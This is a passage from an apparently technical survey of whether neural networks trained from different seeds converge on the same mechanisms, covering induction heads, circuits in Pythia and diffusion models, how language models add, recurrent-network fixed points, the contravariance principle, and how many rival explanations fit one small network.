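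*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) extends the comparison to eight small open models and reports strong induction attention in all of them. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a random head would score about 0.01. Ablating that head significantly reduced copying in OPT-125m and two Pythia models, but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage. The attention pattern therefore recurs more reliably than the importance of any single head.

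Removing only the best head is a weak test when other heads can perform the same function. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ablated every induction head in three models while the models predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

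### The dispute over learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues' larger hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text in a prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" should lead the model to answer "small". The model can't produce that answer by copying, because "small" does not appear in the prompt.

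Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a competing explanation for in-context learning, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for a task. They then scramble the answers in a new prompt so that its examples are useless, and replace the head's output on that prompt with the average. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

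Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads on one measure included none of the top 2 per cent on the other. But the scores were correlated, so ablating induction heads also removed some heads that carried task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

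The older measure, the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave the opposite result: induction heads mattered more in models with at least 345 million parameters. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from using one name for two abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same division in three newer models: a baseline, one that gained layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the baseline did.

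Yin and Steinhardt take their results as a challenge to strong universality, because the two kinds of head have similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model but very different effects in large ones. The results are less of a problem for a schema of copying, because they narrow the range of behaviour the schema explains but give no reason to doubt its steps.

Models may need induction heads before they can develop function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads in Pythia began as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction, so Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that copying is a stepping stone. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing how they trained a model with a billion parameters. They excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching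 pair, about 32 per cent of the data, so that learning to copy would do little to reduce the loss.

The model with altered training was 66 per cent less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. It had fewer and weaker induction heads, but function-vector heads still developed. On 34 tasks whose answers the model had to produce rather than copy, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, it scored 22.1 per cent, against the ordinary model's 15.1 per cent. This is better evidence about whether induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads than watching heads change, because the team intervened on training. It isn't conclusive, since some induction heads remained and the main results come from one seed for each training recipe.

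The copying schema may also have a more abstract relative. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) reports heads that copy whole words or names in four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a word consists of several tokens, these "concept" induction heads attend to its last token, where the model tends to store the word's meaning. Ablating them in Llama-2-7b damaged translation but left the copying of nonsense intact. Ablating the token-level heads instead damaged the copying of nonsense but left translation intact, and the model began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated exactly. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8b was given a Python loop to copy and wrote an equivalent one-line expression.

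Both kinds of head find an earlier item and reproduce what belongs next, but explaining why a model paraphrases after its token-level heads are removed takes two schemas, or one with two routes. Although a single schema whose filler is either a token or a meaning could describe both kinds, it would hide the difference that the ablations revealed. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b resembled Llama-2-7b, but removing token-level heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

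### The same steps with different heads

Induction heads are also parts of larger circuits. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked several such circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and its developers saved 154 checkpoints during training.

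Their most detailed case is the sentence about John and Mary at the store, which a model should complete with "Mary" because John is the one giving the drink. They reverse-engineered the circuit in Pythia-160m at the end of training and found three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

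They then tested whether the same steps held at other points in training. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads in the named role by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the next stage. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent (above 70 per cent for the last step) and stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

The heads filling each role changed during training. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. In another circuit, a head that continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost that function late in training, just as a head six layers later gained it. The description by role remained correct even though a list of head numbers would have gone out of date within a single training run.

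This is among the clearest demonstrations that a schema can stay the same while the components that fill it change. However, with a ratio of 50 per cent, heads that the schema omits could still have considerable influence. Successive versions of one model also aren't independent, since each starts from the previous version's weights.

The comparison between sizes is a stronger test, because each size started from its own weights. The same three steps also scored highly in the larger Pythia models, with some variation. For example, their first step also involved duplicate-token heads, which were absent from the circuit in Pythia-160m. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. All these models come from one family and learned from the same data. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

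Copy-suppression heads can help in one model family and hinder in another. These heads reduce the score of a name that the model is already inclined to predict. In the original GPT-2 circuit, that name is "Mary", the right answer, so the heads hinder the circuit. In Pythia, both names already have high scores when the heads act, and the heads help by reducing the score of "John", which is repeated more often. Finding the same kinds of heads in two models is therefore not enough to establish that they share a mechanism.

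### When the training objective changes

Pythia models all learn to predict the next token. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines a bigger change, in which developers take a finished next-token model and train it further to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. The paper compares Qwen2.5 with its descendant Dream, and Llama-2 with its descendant DiffuLLaMA. All four models have 7 billion parameters.

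For each model and task, the comparison uses the set of 1,000 connections that seemed to contribute most to the answer. Overlap is the number of connections in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Average layer indicates how deep in the model the important components lie.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Overlap, Llama pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
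|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | 0.19 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.09 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.29 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.05 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Number puzzles | 0.01 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.03 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 0.23 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.02 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.19 means about 320 shared connections out of 1,000, and the Qwen pair's overlap of 0.01 for number puzzles means about 16. Kong and colleagues conclude that the models largely keep their old pathways when the earlier text determines the answer, and reorganise them when the answer has to fit constraints on both sides. The depths fit this conclusion better than the overlaps do, because the Qwen pair shares more connections for filling gaps than for "John and Mary", and the Llama pair shares few for any task.

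Low overlap between circuits is also poor evidence that their mechanisms differ. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an extraction from one Pythia model on the same kind of input, even those circuits had different connections but did the same job. A better test of the diffusion models would be to use interventions to check whether they still follow the three steps for "John and Mary", whichever connections they use.

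### Addition as a hard case

The number puzzles ask for an expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, which takes arithmetic as well as planning. Kong and colleagues did not examine how the models add, but three earlier studies did, and their explanations look quite different.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a generalised helix, a line that also winds around several circles:

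$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]$$

The matrix $C$, fitted to each model, maps these nine numbers into the model's activations. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, 36 is 0.6 of a turn and 59 is 0.9. They add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle of period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the two helices using a version of the Clock algorithm known from small networks. Their interventions support the claim that the models use the helix. They did not work out exactly how the MLP blocks turn two helices into one, so this central step remains a grey box.

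Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at single neurons and found what they call a bag of heuristics. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. No neuron is reliable by itself, but their contributions add up to the right answer. According to the paper's title, the models do this without an algorithm.

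Two of their four models were GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied. Differences between models therefore can't explain the disagreement, and a short calculation suggests that both accounts could be true of the same weights. Suppose a neuron reads the period-10 circle of the sum and receives the input

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10}.$$

This is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron would fire only for sums that end in 5, and a researcher would label it a remainder heuristic. A neuron that reads the period-100 circle in the same way, centred on 95 with a threshold of 0.95, would fire for sums from 90 to 100 and look like a range heuristic. Only 95 would make both neurons fire. The sums 95 and 195 share a point on the circle, but the straight part of the helix separates them. On this reading, researchers see separate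 heuristics because they examine individual neurons that each read part of the helix.

In the third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with more interpretable features and followed each feature's influence on the next. One path estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed the exact last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The two paths then combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

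All three accounts fit a coarse schema in which separate parts of the model each narrow down the answer, some by its size and others by its remainder, and the right answer gets the highest total score. The schema could be wrong, because it excludes both a table of memorised sums and the school method, in which the tens digit can't be computed until the carry is known. It also predicts that, in any of these models, replacing only the last-digit information for 59 with that of a number ending in 8 should change the answer from 95 to 94.

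The accounts may still differ in how the model finds the last digit. Haiku seems to look up the pair 6 and 9, whereas a rotation treats every pair alike. Comparing 36 + 59 with 37 + 58, which has the same sum, could distinguish the two methods. If the model uses a lookup table, blocking the entry for 6 and 9 should disrupt only 36 + 59. If it uses a rotation, no part is specific to that pair, and damaging the period-10 circle should affect both calculations.

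Even a clear result in Haiku would leave some doubt, because the Anthropic team's method tends to produce features that are rarely active, and so could split a smooth rotation into separate entries that resemble a table. Researchers could check this by applying the method to GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, where the helix is already known. If features for particular pairs of digits appeared there too, the contrast between table and rotation would probably come from the method. If they did not, there would be better reason to think that Haiku adds differently.

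## What makes training runs converge on one mechanism

Induction heads formed in every ordinary transformer with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined. That alone is weak evidence about the next model, which may have a different design, dataset or training procedure. Knowing why the heads form would give us better grounds for a prediction. They should still form under a different training procedure if a network has no other good way to copy, but something else could form if there are many other ways and the usual procedure just makes this one more likely.

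Researchers can separate these possibilities most easily in recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which take so little compute to train that researchers can train thousands of them. An RNN processes a sequence one step at a time, computing a new list of activations, called its state, from the current input and its previous state. Neuroscientists often train RNNs on simple tasks as models of brain circuits.

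### Fixed points in a simple memory

Suppose an RNN has to remember whether the last pulse it received was 1 or −1, and receives an input of 0 between pulses. One unit is enough:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 4x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ is the state, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. A fixed point is a state that stays the same when the input is 0. This network has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. From a state of 0.9, the network moves to 0.95 and then 0.96, so 0.96 is stable. From 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, so 0 is unstable. An input pulse of −1 moves the state from 0.96 to −0.97, and it then settles at −0.96. The network stores its memory in the two stable points, and the unstable point is the boundary between them.

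Three such units side by side can store three bits. They have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, of which eight are stable, one for each combination of bits. The stable points lie at the corners of a cube, with the unstable points between them.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested whether trained networks share such an arrangement. They used three tasks: this three-bit memory, producing a sine wave whose frequency depended on the input, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. For each task, they combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each combination from 30 seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

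The geometry of the activations varied considerably. Networks fell into groups by architecture and activation function when compared by how well a linear map could align their activations. A trained network could be more similar to an untrained one than to another trained network with a different activation function.

The fixed points varied much less. For the memory task, the team started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where its state went. The resulting graphs, with fixed points as nodes and transitions as arrows, were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each input frequency, and their activations circled around it. In the adding task, they had an approximate line of fixed points, and the position along the line recorded the running total. But the line's structure varied with the activation function,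 and the more elaborate architectures spread the total over more dimensions than the simplest one.

A graph of fixed points works as a mechanism schema because it specifies states and the transitions between them without naming any units. The evidence that the schema recurs has two weaknesses. First, the method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the team excluded the others from the memory comparison. These were fewer than 10 per cent of the total, but they were the networks most likely to work differently. Second, finding eight stable states comes close to restating the memory task, which requires the network to hold eight combinations while no input arrives, so the transitions between the states are more informative.

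### A choice that the task leaves open

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests whether such tasks require fixed points. The method trains one network in the usual way, then trains another with a penalty for activity that a linear map could predict from the first. Repeating this pushes each new network away from all the earlier ones. On every task, the alternative networks stopped relying on fixed points and kept the information in activity that changed over time, so the tasks allow other mechanisms. Some of these networks outperformed the usual solutions on difficult inputs unlike those in training.

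Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, explain such a preference mathematically for one simple task. A network receives a pulse of size $z$ and has to output $z$ after a delay $\tau$, while its output at other times does not matter. The network is linear, with recurrent weights $W$, input weights $b$ and output weights $c$, and it solves the task whenever

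$$c^\top e^{(-I+W)\tau}\,b = 1.$$

For a network of 100 units, this is one equation in 10,200 weights, so it has an enormous number of solutions. Two very different kinds are stores and relays. A store holds the value along a single direction that hardly decays. A relay passes the signal along a chain of units and amplifies it on the way, so activity is high only around the time of the output.

The store needs only small weights but is active throughout the delay, while the relay needs large weights but little activity. To choose between them, Qian and Pehlevan add the two costs together:

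$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\int_0^\infty \lVert x(t)\rVert^2\,dt\right] + \lambda\left(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the total activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. When $\lambda$ is very large, the best solution is a store. When it is close to zero, a long relay is nearly optimal. With a delay of 10 and a pulse of 1, a store has a total activity of more than 10, whereas a relay of 100 units can reduce this to about 0.3. For intermediate $\lambda$, the best length for a simple chain grows as $\lambda^{-1/4}$, so dividing $\lambda$ by 16 roughly doubles the length.

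Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent produces the store even without an added penalty, provided that the weights start small. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. A hundred seeds could therefore all produce a store even though the task does not require one.

Noise also shifts this balance, because a relay amplifies it along with the signal. A network that has to tolerate noise therefore cannot reduce its activity as much. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) likewise find that noise inside a linear RNN can strongly favour some of its otherwise equivalent solutions. Both results come from linear networks, although Qian and Pehlevan report qualitatively similar behaviour in nonlinear ones.

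### The contravariance principle

The recall task has so many solutions partly because it is easy. Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that succeed are more likely to be alike. They call one task harder than another if every solution to it also solves the other. For example, a network that can remember eight bits can also remember three, since we can ignore the other five. The solutions to the harder task are therefore a subset of the solutions to the easier one, so there cannot be more of them. Showing that networks trained on harder tasks resemble one another more closely requires evidence beyond this definition.

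Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, collected such evidence from 3,400 RNNs. Solution degeneracy is the extent to which networks that perform equally well differ from one another. The four tasks were remembering several bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, the team trained 50 networks from different starting weights until they reached the same low error, then measured how much they differed in three respects:

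- Behaviour: how much the networks' errors varied when the trial or the delay was twice as long as in training.
- Dynamics: how far apart the networks were in the rules by which their states changed over time, after allowing for rotations. The team estimated each rule from the network's activity.
- Weights: how far apart the recurrent weights were after the best reordering of the units.

They made the tasks harder mainly by adding inputs and outputs. In the comparison task, they also tried a longer delay and an extra output for the size of the difference.

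| Change | Differences in behaviour | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Stronger feature learning | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty that simplifies the weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal representations from their random starting state. The penalties pushed the weights either towards zero or towards a few dominant patterns.

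The results for dynamics and behaviour support the contravariance principle. The weights were more spread out on harder tasks, where the principle predicts fewer solutions, but this may not contradict it, because the principle covers every possible solution and training reaches only some of them. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks moved the weights further from their random starting values, which could spread the networks more widely even though fewer solutions exist.

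Some of the measured differences in weights may also not reflect any difference in what the networks compute. The units use tanh, so flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Reordering the units does not remove this sign difference, which adds more distance when the weights are larger. If harder tasks led to larger weights, networks trained on them would appear further apart for this reason alone.

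We would expect more similar dynamics and more varied weights if networks shared a schema but filled its roles differently. But an average distance cannot establish that they share one, because fifty networks could become more alike on average and still fall into two groups with different mechanisms. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work.

The table also simplifies the effect of size. Widening a network usually weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics of different runs less alike. Larger networks became more consistent only when the team scaled the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning constant. The result therefore may not hold for larger networks trained in other ways.

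### Minimal solutions to hard tasks

Cao and Yamins stated their principle informally, without an exact measure of difficulty. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines such a measure and proves a version of the principle for networks with ReLU or similar units. It calls layers from two networks weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's values into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

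Their first theorem states conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. A ReLU unit's output bends at zero, where the unit switches from inactive to active. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned just before one ReLU layer and also just before the next. A linear map cannot remove a bend, so the bends in one network must coincide with bends in the other, which forces the units to match.

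The argument covers only units that the task uses, meaning that its inputs fall on both sides of the bend and a later layer reads the result. In network A, the total entering unit 1 is never negative on the four XOR cases, so its ReLU has no effect there and only unit 2 counts as used. The difficulty of a task for a given layer is $m$, the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can reach a given error. If the layer has $d$ units, then

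$$\text{share of units that match} \ge \frac{m}{d}.$$

If every solution to a task needs to use at least 80 units, then at least 80 per cent of the units must match in a layer of 100, but only 8 per cent must match in a layer of 1,000.

A second set of theorems assumes only weak alignment at the last layer. For sufficiently small solutions to sufficiently hard tasks, the alignment spreads back through all the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that some convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. This conclusion depends on the conditions, because using as few units as possible is not enough by itself to make two solutions agree. Networks A and B give the same outputs on the four XOR cases, and no network with a single hidden ReLU unit can solve XOR. But no linear map turns either hidden layer into the other, because each layer gives identical activations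 for a different pair of inputs.

### Margin maximisation

For modular addition, theorists have derived the features that networks learn as well as the conditions for similarity. *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) starts from the network's margin. On one input, the margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one, and the network's margin is the smallest across all inputs. The usual training loss keeps falling as margins grow, even after every answer is right. Larger weights produce larger margins, but a penalty on weights keeps the weights from growing freely. As the penalty approaches zero, the network with the lowest combined loss and penalty approaches the largest margin possible for its total weight size.

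The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer, no biases and at least $4(p-1)$ units, which is 232 for $p = 59$. Each unit squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain every pair of inputs, that training finds the best possible solution, and that weight size is measured differently than in ordinary weight decay.

Each unit contributes $(u(a) + v(b))^2\,w(c)$ to the logit of answer $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are lists of weights. The main argument replaces the smallest margin with an average over all inputs and wrong answers, since the smallest can never exceed the average. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the margins unchanged, so we can assume that the values of $w$ add up to zero. When we expand the square and take the average, the terms with $u(a)^2$ and $v(b)^2$ cancel, because each multiplies a sum over all of $w$.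 The unit's contribution is then proportional to

$$\sum_{a,b} u(a)\,v(b)\,w(a+b).$$

We can write $u$, $v$ and $w$ as sums of waves. Waves of different frequencies cancel in this expression, so each frequency contributes separately, in proportion to the product of its three amplitudes. If a frequency has a share $s$ of a unit's squared weight, the most it can contribute is proportional to $s^{3/2}$. The total can therefore be largest when a unit uses a single frequency. A unit that splits its squared weight equally between two frequencies can reach at most $2 \times 0.5^{3/2}$, or about 71 per cent, of that maximum.

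The network still has to make its smallest margin as large as the average, which requires all the wrong answers to tie. They tie when the network uses every frequency equally. With $p = 11$, the five frequencies give the right answer a score of 5 and every wrong answer −0.5, a lead of 1.10 per frequency. The earlier run with frequencies 1 and 3 had a lead of only 0.65 per frequency. The theorem therefore predicts that each unit uses one frequency and that the network as a whole uses all of them.

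The simplest networks in McCracken and colleagues' study fit this prediction, although they had ReLU units. The networks with trainable embeddings or more layers learned only a few frequencies, but the theorem does not cover them.

Morwani and colleagues also proved a theorem for other groups, in which each unit uses a single irreducible representation. This agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' description of their networks. The theorem cannot settle the dispute over cosets, though, because it assumes that units square their inputs, and the dispute is about how ReLU units do the calculation.

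### Symmetry and the cost of activity

Waves also follow from the simpler fact that no number on the clock is special. Suppose a function $g$ keeps its shape when we shift every input by one, so that $g(a+1) = \lambda g(a)$ for some constant $\lambda$. Then $g(a) = \lambda^a g(0)$. After $p$ steps we are back at the starting number, so $\lambda^p$ must equal 1. The only such functions are complex-valued waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the clock.

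*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that if a network's output stays the same under all the operations of a finite group, then under certain conditions its weights form a Fourier transform on that group. This is a reason to expect waves in another network trained on a task with the same symmetry, whatever its seed.

Symmetry arguments of this kind do not explain why individual neurons recur across training runs. A layer could represent two independent features, X and Y, with one neuron for each, or with one neuron for their sum and another for their difference. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that penalties, such as one on squared activations, determine which option a network uses. Suppose X and Y are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With one neuron for each,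 the squared activations total 0.67 on average. With the sum and difference, scaled to have the same total variance and with a constant added to keep the difference from going negative, they total 1.17.

A network that cannot have negative activations and is penalized for activity should give each feature its own neuron, provided the features occur in a sufficiently wide range of combinations in the task. This might help explain why some neurons recur across language models trained from different seeds, but Whittington and Dorrell's evidence comes mainly from neuroscience and small networks.

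### Explaining a mechanism through its training

These results explain a mechanism by what training favours rather than by examining a finished network. Two papers from 2026 argue that the field should do more of this. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. They point to five kinds of progress: simplified cases that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and behaviours that recur in many systems.

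Simon and colleagues are optimistic mainly because researchers already know the rules by which a network learns. Researchers can inspect the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, and can record every weight during training. The hard part is understanding how these interact. Simon and colleagues want the theory to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions and have clearly stated limits.

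Learning mechanics mostly concerns coarse quantities, such as how performance changes with the size of a network. A successful law of that kind could predict a model's loss but not whether it contains induction heads. Simon and colleagues compare their programme to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect each to support the other. The work on modular addition shows how this could happen, since researchers found the waves by taking networks apart and theorists later derived them from an account of training.

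Biderman and colleagues argue that explaining a finished model's output does not show why the model developed that behaviour. An account of the training process would apply to any model the process produces. They propose to measure progress by three increasingly demanding abilities: predicting a property before training ends, intervening when training is heading toward an undesirable result, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the property. They add that accurate prediction isn't enough, because someone could fit a curve to past runs without understanding them.

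By this standard, the explanation of induction heads is fairly advanced. Olsson and colleagues used it to change an architecture so that one layer could do what had previously taken two. But nobody has derived induction heads from a large language model's data and training procedure nearly as completely as in the margin argument.

Biderman and colleagues also point out that comparing models across seeds requires deciding what needs explaining. They cite work that found that when models are on the verge of acquiring an ability, different seeds can fall into distinct clusters that generalise in different ways and have different internal mechanisms. Averaging over seeds treats these differences as noise, and the result may not describe any of the models.

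### Where runs should diverge

The same theories that explain convergence also predict where it should fail, most clearly when solutions are exactly tied. In modular addition with $p = 11$, nothing in the task favours frequencies 1 and 3 over frequencies 2 and 5. If a network uses only two frequencies, the choice between these pairs must depend on something else, such as the random starting weights. This choice doesn't arise if a network uses all five frequencies. We should therefore expect all runs to use waves, but the frequencies to differ between runs that use only some of the available ones.

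Ties can also occur between whole mechanisms. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that RNNs trained with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to several tasks. The solutions fell into a handful of classes, and a network's activity on familiar inputs partly predicted its class. For such a task, a short list of schemas would be more accurate than one schema broad enough to cover every network.

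Sometimes only part of a mechanism varies between training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studies RNNs that produce different rhythms. The group of neurons responsible for the theta rhythm was relatively independent of the other groups in most runs, but other aspects of the internal structure differed. A schema for these networks could specify the theta group and leave the rest open.

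Spare capacity is another source of divergence, because the task does not constrain units it doesn't require. This is why Yamins and Nayebi's guarantee weakens as a layer gets wider. But Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike, so divergence depends on what training does with the spare units as well as how many there are. Penalties that simplify the weights also made networks more consistent, perhaps because they removed structure that the task did not need.

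Ambiguous training data fit more than one rule. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a version of XOR with a third input that separates the two classes by a distance $\Delta$. A network can solve it either by using the third input or by combining the other two. When $\Delta$ is large, networks with one hidden layer use the third input and represent the four cases with two neurons. When $\Delta$ is small, they use the other two inputs and give each case its own neuron.

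The paper that introduced the task explains the switch as a race between two solutions that networks learn at different speeds. Whittington and Dorrell show that a difference in how much energy the two solutions use predicts the same switch. Under either explanation, the two solutions are almost equally favoured at some intermediate value of $\Delta$, where small differences between seeds could determine which one a network learns. Training many seeds at a range of $\Delta$ values would test this. The networks should form two distinct groups near the switch and only one far from it.

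Ordinary XOR allows a similar test. Networks A and B give different outputs at (½, ½), which is not one of the four training cases. If that point were added to the training data with a target of 0, B would still fit all the data but A would not. If some runs end in solutions like A because the data are ambiguous, those solutions should then disappear.

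## Several explanations of one network

To say that two training runs ended in the same mechanism, researchers have to know which mechanism each network has. The usual tests may not identify it, because several incompatible explanations can pass them even for one behaviour of one network.

Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. Suppose we want to know two numbers but can only measure their sum, which is 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7, or 4 and 6, and we would need a different kind of measurement to find out, because measuring the sum again won't help. An explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria single it out.

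### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, trained to compute XOR, had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Each explanation consisted of an algorithm made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the places in the network that carry out each gate.

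They tested the two main strategies for finding such an explanation. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute, as most studies of circuits in language models do. The second is to propose an algorithm and then search the network for parts that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables should, which is how researchers use causal abstraction.

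For the circuit-first strategy, the team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. They then tried to label each neuron in the successful circuits with a logic gate. A labelling passed if the neurons' activations determined the gates' values and each gate's value followed from those of the gates feeding into it. For the algorithm-first strategy, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and tried to map each one onto the network, requiring perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

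| Question about the XOR network | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| Which gates does a given circuit contain? | 535.8 labellings on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Both of the two tested |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

These totals overstate the number of truly different explanations. A circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as a new circuit, and some labellings may differ only because every gate has to be 0 or 1. Suppose we split unit 1 of network A into two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight. Each copy has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are 1. The copy is an OR gate if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2. With unit 2 as an AND gate, the labels determine the output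 as long as at least one copy is an OR gate, so three of the four labellings pass. A schema that calls both copies adders doesn't have to choose where to draw the line.

The difference between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss as a matter of labelling, because each passed a causal test perfectly in the same network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

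Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, as the contravariance principle predicts. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about language models, which nobody can search this way.

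An algorithm can fit networks from two training runs by chance. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to build XOR from gates within a limited depth. Suppose each of two networks passed the tests for a random 14 of them. The two lists would have about a 99 per cent chance of sharing at least one algorithm. Finding an algorithm that fits both networks would then be almost no evidence of a shared mechanism, unless the researcher also knew how often that algorithm fits networks that work differently.

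### Alignment maps that fit anything

The number of algorithms that fit a network also depends on how freely a researcher may match an algorithm's variables to the network's activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this mapping is unrestricted, almost any algorithm for a task can fit almost any network that solves it. The XOR networks are enough to show how this happens.

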